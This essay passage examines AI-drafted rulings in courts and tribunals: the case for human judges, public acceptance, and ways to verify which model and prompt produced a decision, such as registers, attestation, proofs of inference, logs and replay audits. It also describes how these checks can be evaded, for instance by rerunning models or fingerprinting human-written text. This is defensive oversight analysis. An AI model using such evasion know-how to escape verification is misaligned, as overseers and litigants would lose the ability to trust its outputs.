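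Members could also record a provisional result before they open the draft. This would take longer because they would have to read the file first, but the tribunal promised they would do that. It would also show how often the draft changed their minds, and experts could then check whether the changes were improvements.

Pinna suggests a simpler principle, that judges should spend the time AI saves on critical checking rather than on more rulings. The principle is good, but it conflicts with courts' usual reason for adopting AI, which is to issue more rulings.

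### The case for a human judge

One response to unreliable checking is to insist that a human judge decide the case from the beginning. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge, HackerNoon reports. Vos thinks AI can probably never be such a tribunal under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, although he acknowledges that others disagree.

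Part of the argument is about who can be held to account for a ruling. A litigant cannot sue a human judge over a ruling, as *Phillips v. Parlade* shows, but a disciplinary body can ask her to explain it and remove her if her answer is bad enough. In principle, she can also stand trial. When a model errs, the only people who can be removed are those who chose to use it.

Vos adds that a judge's decision differs from other official decisions because it comes last. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Edinburgh in April 2026, he compared it with a government decision about someone's pension. The government may use AI to set the amount, but a court is the person's last chance to challenge it. If the court used a similar system, it could make the same mistake. An automated appeal that also averaged income would not have helped Robodebt's recipients.

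This argument supports a human judge at the end of the process more strongly than one at every stage. Vos asks whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human in every case. A city could let the model decide deposit disputes first and give either party a free hearing before a person on request. However, many people would never ask for one, because they might not know they could or might take a confidently worded four-page decision as final. The tribunal would have to make it easy to request a hearing, perhaps with a box to tick on the decision.

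People also care about being heard. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) reviews decades of psychological research on this. In laboratory studies, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that participants thought a result was fairer, whatever it was, when the parties had more control over presenting their evidence and arguments. Later studies of real courts found that people who considered the procedure fair were more likely to accept a decision and obey it.

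The psychologist Tom Tyler identified four things people look for in a procedure: a chance to present their case, an authority that is trying to be fair, respectful treatment, and neutrality. A machine might be neutral, or at least appear so, and it can receive arguments. It is harder to see how it could try to be fair, or how its politeness could show people that society takes them seriously. Peluso Lopes concludes that AI can damage people's sense of fairness in ways that human judging does not.

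But many human tribunals also do badly by these standards. The housing tribunal decides on paper, so the tenant never meets the member who signs her decision. She would lose less if a model replaced that member than if it replaced a judge who had listened to her for an hour. If being heard is what matters, a tribunal might do more for her by using AI to clear its simple cases and using the time saved to hold hearings.

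Lyria Bennett Moses warns in UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* (2026) that people could lose confidence in the whole legal system if AI made the decisions, however good they were. She also fears that judges who edit AI drafts will gradually lose the skill of judging, and with it the ability to recognise a bad draft. Her example of what human judges contribute is *Mabo*, the 1992 case in which Australia's highest court departed from earlier law to recognise Indigenous people's rights to land. A system that followed precedent faithfully would have reached the opposite result.

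Few deposit disputes change the law as *Mabo* did. But judges often learn that a rule works badly by repeatedly seeing it produce absurd results in small cases. If a model decided all of these cases, somebody would have to read a sample of them for signs that the law needed changing.

### The case against insisting on one

A right to a human judge is of little use to someone who has to wait years for a hearing. More than 79,600 criminal cases were waiting in the Crown Court in England and Wales at the end of 2025, and the government expected that the number could reach 100,000 by 2028. Vos argues that once machines prove at least as reliable as judges, litigants may well prefer a decision in minutes at little or no cost. He expects machine decisions to begin with calculations such as compensation for injuries.

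People already accept some machine decisions. According to Vos, eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human involvement. But an eBay customer who loses can still go to court, so the comparison is a better argument for automating an early stage of a dispute than the last one.

The other main reply is that human judges are inconsistent too. Vos says it is illogical to hold AI to a different standard when people already tolerate errors and bias in judges. The experiments on sympathy, sentencing and choice of law give him plenty of support. Peluso Lopes answers that the two kinds of bias are not equivalent, because errors in AI systems can be hidden in opaque associations and repeated on a much larger scale. This is a good argument for auditing AI more thoroughly than individual judges, but it does not show that a well-audited system would be less fair than an unaudited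 judge.

Vos's compromise is that courts should not impose machine decisions on people without their free and fully informed consent, and that replacing human judges in the courts would need legislation. Commercial parties can already agree to machine decisions in private arbitration. Free consent is harder to get in a public court, where a claimant might have to choose between a machine today and a judge in three years. Her choice would be free only if the wait for a judge were tolerable.

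### What the public would accept

Vos thinks younger people are less hostile than lawyers to letting a machine decide their cases, because they care more about solutions than process. That partly conflicts with the research on procedure, which finds that people care a great deal about how authorities treat them.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which members of the public rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than equivalent ones before AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that was easier to interpret. An AI judge that did both could seem about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

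So people do not seem to regard a human judge as indispensable, and courts could win some acceptance by improving the procedure. But the participants read about imaginary cases, and someone who has just lost her home in a real one may feel differently. One widely reported scandal could also change opinion quickly. Acceptance isn't evidence of reliability either, because a hearing and a clear explanation would make even a bad system more acceptable.

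People who work in courts want firmer rules than most of them have. In UNESCO's survey, 73% of respondents said that mandatory regulation and guidelines for AI in the judiciary were necessary. The company in Oristano learned that the judge had used AI only because the judge forgot to delete a sentence. Neither the survey nor the experiments show whether the public accepts such undisclosed use, because participants in the experiments knew which judge was human.

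## Proposals for checking that the system in use is the system that was tested

When a court discloses that it uses AI, litigants still have to trust its word about which AI it used. Suppose the housing tribunal has tested its system properly and published a report that names the model, reprints the prompt and gives an error rate of 1% on 3,000 closed files. A tenant who loses her case six months later can read the report, but the decision she received would look much the same if a different model or prompt had produced it.

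A tribunal that rents its model over the internet may not itself know whether it is using the model that was tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a supplier could save money unnoticed, such as running a smaller model, storing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) less precisely, or dropping the earlier parts of a long text. Software faults can do similar damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies offering the open model Kimi K2 scored only 61–72% on a rough measure of similarity to a reference version. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks.

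### A register of fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the prompt changes the whole code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests a trusted registry of models, their audits and the findings. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches stricter rules for an international agreement, under which developers would register fingerprints of models and their surrounding software with an independent body and run only approved systems.

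For the tribunal, a register could work like this:

1. Before the test, the tribunal calculates fingerprints of the weights, the prompt, the settings and the software that prepares each file.
2. An independent registrar records them with the date.
3. The testers confirm that the system they tested has those fingerprints, and the registrar attaches their report.
4. Every decision cites the register entry.

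This proves what the tribunal promised and when, so the tribunal could not later pass off a new prompt as the old one. But a clerk can still print the right entry number on a decision that came from another system, so there is no proof that the tribunal kept its promise.

The register costs almost nothing and works for any language model whose weights the tribunal holds. If the tribunal rents the model, only the supplier can calculate the fingerprint of the weights. A tribunal that fears landlords will tailor their submissions to its prompt can register the prompt's fingerprint and show the text only to auditors. It should add random characters to the prompt before calculating the fingerprint, or an outsider could guess the wording and check each guess against the register.

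### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can produce evidence of what software they are running, a process engineers call attestation. As the machine starts, a security chip takes a fingerprint of each program before the program runs. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key that no other chip has. A separate server compares the list with the approved one and releases the model's decryption key only if the two match.

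Modern processors and some AI chips already have the necessary features, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, so this approach works for large models now. It needs suitable chips and careful engineering, but far less extra computing than a mathematical proof. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a scheme of this kind in June 2025 and called it "just a sketch". Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data, which is a different aim from convincing a sceptical litigant.

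With attestation, the tenant has to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its keys and firmware, instead of the tribunal. As noze notes, NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee for its H100 chip. This matters because whoever runs the machine can open it, and those are the people the tenant doubts. The machine would be safer in a data centre with no stake in deposit disputes than on the tribunal's premises.

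The prompt needs a separate check because it usually reaches the model as data, after the chip has finished checking the programs. An administrator could add a line favouring landlords without changing the attestation, unless the approved software rejects any prompt whose fingerprint isn't on the register.

### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret parts. A supplier could use one to show that its registered model produced the tenant's draft while keeping the weights secret.

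The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint. When the model writes the draft, the supplier's software records the intermediate results of billions of additions and multiplications, commits to those too, and expresses the rules of the arithmetic as equations between polynomials. The checker tests the equations at random points that the supplier could not predict when it made its commitments. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if there are *N* points to choose from, a false equation passes with a probability of at most:

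*d*/*N*

Solberg (2026) describes *Sable*, a proof system that draws most of its random points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Even for a polynomial of degree one million, a false equation would have less than a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing.

Such proofs have become much faster. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, handles about 110 tokens a second with the same model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* came out later that month.

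| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
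| Covers random word choice | No | Yes |

(The two comparisons of computing time use different baselines.)

FlashProve's length limit is too low for the tribunal, since a four-page decision alone would exceed it. *Sable* could handle many deposit disputes. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, and at the same hourly price a 16,384-token file would cost about 28 cents. Proving 10,000 such files a year would take one graphics processor about 46 days and cost roughly $2,750. A tribunal could easily afford that, but it would have to use an open model with published weights, because *Sable*'s proofs would gradually reveal secret weights.

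It would also have to change how the model calculates. Ordinary services round numbers in ways that vary with the hardware and workload, while both systems prove an exact whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers scored 192 ordinary replies against FlashProve's version, none matched its top choice at every position. The tribunal can avoid this mismatch by testing the whole-number version and using it for real cases. The loss of quality may be small. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

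Song wants to avoid the conversion and also keep hidden prompts secret. *FlashProve-Next* checks random parts of the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding. But by default it would accept a response in which just under half of the tokens broke the rules. That is reasonable for catching a supplier that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because the substitution changes nearly everything. It is inadequate for a tribunal, where changing "landlord" to "tenant" in the last line reverses the decision. Song explicitly leaves such small tampering out of scope.

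*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also gives up some certainty for speed. The supplier commits to the whole calculation, and the client checks a randomly chosen path through it. Anchuri and colleagues report that, on a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. A check misses tampering outside the chosen path, so the method needs repeated checks and a penalty large enough to deter cheating.

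Even a perfect proof that a draft came from the registered model and prompt would not stop an official from rerunning the model until it produced the result they wanted. Suppose that rerunning the model on a close case has an 8% chance of reversing the result. An official who wants the landlord to win could run it up to ten times and would get a suitable draft in about 57% of the close cases the tenant should have won (1 − 0.92¹⁰). To prevent this, the tribunal has to fix the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, before anyone sees a draft. *Sable* can include a seed that depends on a number the client supplies, so the tenant could contribute one when she files her complaint.

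### Logs that show later changes

A tamper-evident log records each run of the model, including the case number, the time, the seed, and fingerprints of the input, prompt and draft. The software calculates a code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the fingerprint function. If someone alters an entry from March, its code changes, and so does every code after it. The tribunal publishes the latest code every evening, perhaps in the official gazette, so anyone who kept an old code can tell if earlier entries were changed.

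Arranging the fingerprints in a tree lets the tenant check that her case is in the log without seeing anyone else's. With 10,000 cases, she needs only 14 codes, which together take up less than half a kilobyte.

Logs take few resources and work with every language model, including rented ones. They prove that nobody has changed the record since publication, but the record could have been false from the start. Someone also has to switch logging on. According to noze, request logging is off by default on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models.

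### Running the case again

An auditor with the log can take a past case, give the same input and prompt to a trusted copy of the model, and compare the results. But the results can differ even when the model is the same. In one study cited by Karvonen and colleagues, the same request produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs with random word choice switched off.

Their method, *DiFR*, compares the two systems one token at a time. A model gives every possible next token a score, adds some random noise and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor's copy adds the same noise. For each token in the tribunal's draft, the auditor calculates:

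(*s*ₐ + *T* × *g*ₐ) − (*s*ₜ + *T* × *g*ₜ)

Here *s* is the score that the auditor's copy gives a token, *g* is the noise and *T* is a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The subscript *a* marks the token the auditor's copy would pick, and *t* marks the token in the tribunal's draft. The result is zero when the two tokens match, as they did over 98% of the time. It is small when rounding tipped a close choice, and tends to be larger when the draft came from a different system. With 300 tokens, about half a page, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly identify a model with weights stored at lower precision.

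This adds no work for the tribunal when it produces the draft. The auditor's check is also faster than the original run, because the copy of the model can process the finished draft in one pass instead of generating it word by word. But the auditor needs the model's weights, so a tribunal that runs an open model can have its cases replayed today, while one that rents a closed model depends on the supplier's help. A tribunal that rents a model should also have a contract that keeps the old version available for as long as decisions can be appealed, since suppliers regularly retire models.

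*TOPLOC* makes replay easier by storing a small fingerprint of the model's internal activity, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues found it less successful at detecting small changes in precision, and they raise a more serious objection for a court. An official could write the decision without the model, then run the text through the approved model and obtain a valid fingerprint. Comparing the word choices in the decision with those the model makes under a fixed seed would expose this.

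### What a valid proof leaves open

If the tribunal does all of this, the tenant can be confident that the registered model, with the registered prompt, produced her draft from a particular input. She still has other reasons to doubt the decision, and people with authority to investigate need to examine them.

| What remains unproved | Institutional check |
|---|---|
| The tested model was good | Independent auditors with access to the test files, prompt and staff |
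| The model received all the evidence | Both parties receive the exact input and can correct it |
| The tribunal treated similar cases alike | Random samples of all complaints, and published statistics |
| The member read the draft before signing | Deliberately flawed drafts, and protection for whistleblowers |

Someone can register the fingerprint of a bad model, or a prompt written to tilt the results, as SweetREX's may have been. An auditor therefore has to read the prompt and rerun the test on fresh files.

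Missing evidence is harder to find because the proof starts from whatever input the model received. The same problem affects the system in *Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023), which checks whether a model treats groups equally. The model's owner posts encrypted results on a public board, and anyone can verify the calculation without seeing the data. But the system assumes that the owner submits honest data. Toreini and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable and suggest that outsiders could supply some of the data if it is not. In a deposit dispute, the outsider would be the tenant, who could see that her photograph of the floor was missing if she received the exact text that went to the model.

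Selective routing, where a tribunal sends some cases to a different system, can go undetected even if every proof is valid. The tribunal might send 9,000 disputes to the registered system and 1,000, all involving its city's largest landlord, to another one. An auditor who draws cases from the registered system's log would never see those 1,000, so the sample has to come from the list of complaints filed. The tribunal should also publish how many cases went to each system and who won. If landlords won 60% of cases in one system and 75% in the other, the cases might be different, but somebody would have to explain the gap.

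Software can record that a member had a file open for 15 minutes but not whether she read it, which her colleagues may know. Journalists learned of SweetREX because HUD employees talked to them. Colleen Taylor instead took her concerns about Robodebt to the head of the department running it, and the scheme continued for years. A law that protects whistleblowers therefore has to cover disclosures to an outside body.

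These checks don't help much if the tribunal can ignore the results, as Human Services did with the rulings against averaging. Somebody outside the tribunal's management needs the power to suspend the system, on grounds published in advance. The use of an unregistered prompt in a real case could be enough to justify suspension. The tribunal would also need enough members to keep deciding cases without the system, or the fear of a backlog would discourage anyone from suspending it.

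### How much a sample can show

If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no misuse, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the rate of misuse is below about 1%. At 10,000 decisions a year, misuse could still affect up to about 100. Examining the sample would take one expert about half a year at three hours per decision, so it makes sense to replay every case by computer and have experts examine only the sample.

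The rule assumes that the auditor recognises misuse whenever it is there. If the auditor would notice only a share *q* of misused decisions, the bound becomes about:

3/(*n* × *q*)

With *q* at 60%, a clean sample of 300 supports a bound of only 1.7%, and getting back to 1% takes 500 decisions.

Random sampling can also miss rare, targeted misuse. Suppose someone biases 20 decisions in a year, all in favour of a landlord with 200 disputes. A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 decisions has a 54% chance of missing all 20. A random sample of just 30 from that landlord's disputes has about a 3% chance of missing them all. An auditor should take extra samples wherever somebody would gain most from cheating.

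The tribunal should publish the day's log code before the auditor draws the cases. The auditor should draw them using numbers nobody could have known in advance, such as the next lottery results, so that the tribunal has no chance to alter the chosen files.

### Who audits the auditor

An auditor who sees every file and prompt could misuse that knowledge, go easy on a client or simply do poor work. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem and think cryptography can reduce it. If software can prove the result of a specific test without revealing anything else, small organisations can run audits without anyone having to trust them with the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed verifiable audits as unsolved and warned against relying only on technical fixes.

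*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors, made up of programs, language models and human experts, who vote on whether a model's reasoning is sound. Each stakes money and loses it for voting dishonestly. The design is meant to withstand dishonesty by up to 30% of participants. Its accuracy in tests was only 72.4%, though this was better than the alternatives. Voting offers little protection when auditors miss the same errors, and the risk of losing money may encourage them to vote as they expect others to.

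Simpler precautions would probably help a tribunal more. The city could pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random, so that none has to please the tribunal. An inspector could plant a few decisions made with an altered prompt and see whether the auditor finds them. The auditor could publish its method and results in enough detail for a university to repeat part of the work. With an open model and a published log, a second team could replay the same cases. That team would still need confidential access to the files, which is a reason to have a few trusted institutions instead of one.

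### Auditing the companies and auditing the tribunal

External audits of AI are about to become more common in the United States. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

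The agreement carries out an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. There is also disagreement about who is fit to evaluate the companies. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that officials distrusted the ideological leanings of many safety reviewers, and that former White House AI adviser David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

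The tenant needs different checks from the ones these auditors will make. The auditors are supposed to test whether a company's controls work, particularly those meant to stop models from helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or from breaking into other systems. A company could pass every check while a tribunal that rents its model uses a prompt favouring landlords, because the company does not control the prompt, the case files or the members' habits.

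Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, but an audit of the tribunal should reach the parties, since a tenant whose case went to an unregistered system may have grounds to reopen it. A government can also give an inspector power over a company more easily than over a court. If a ministry could switch off the courts' software, it could use that power to pressure judges who decide cases against the government. The auditor could instead publish its findings and require a body led by judges, within a fixed time, to suspend the system or give reasons for keeping it.

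The tribunal's auditor would still depend on the company's auditor for evidence about the model itself. If the company's auditor recorded the fingerprint of each model it examined, the tribunal's auditor could check whether one of those models had decided the tenant's case. The accord's four layers of control do not include such a record.
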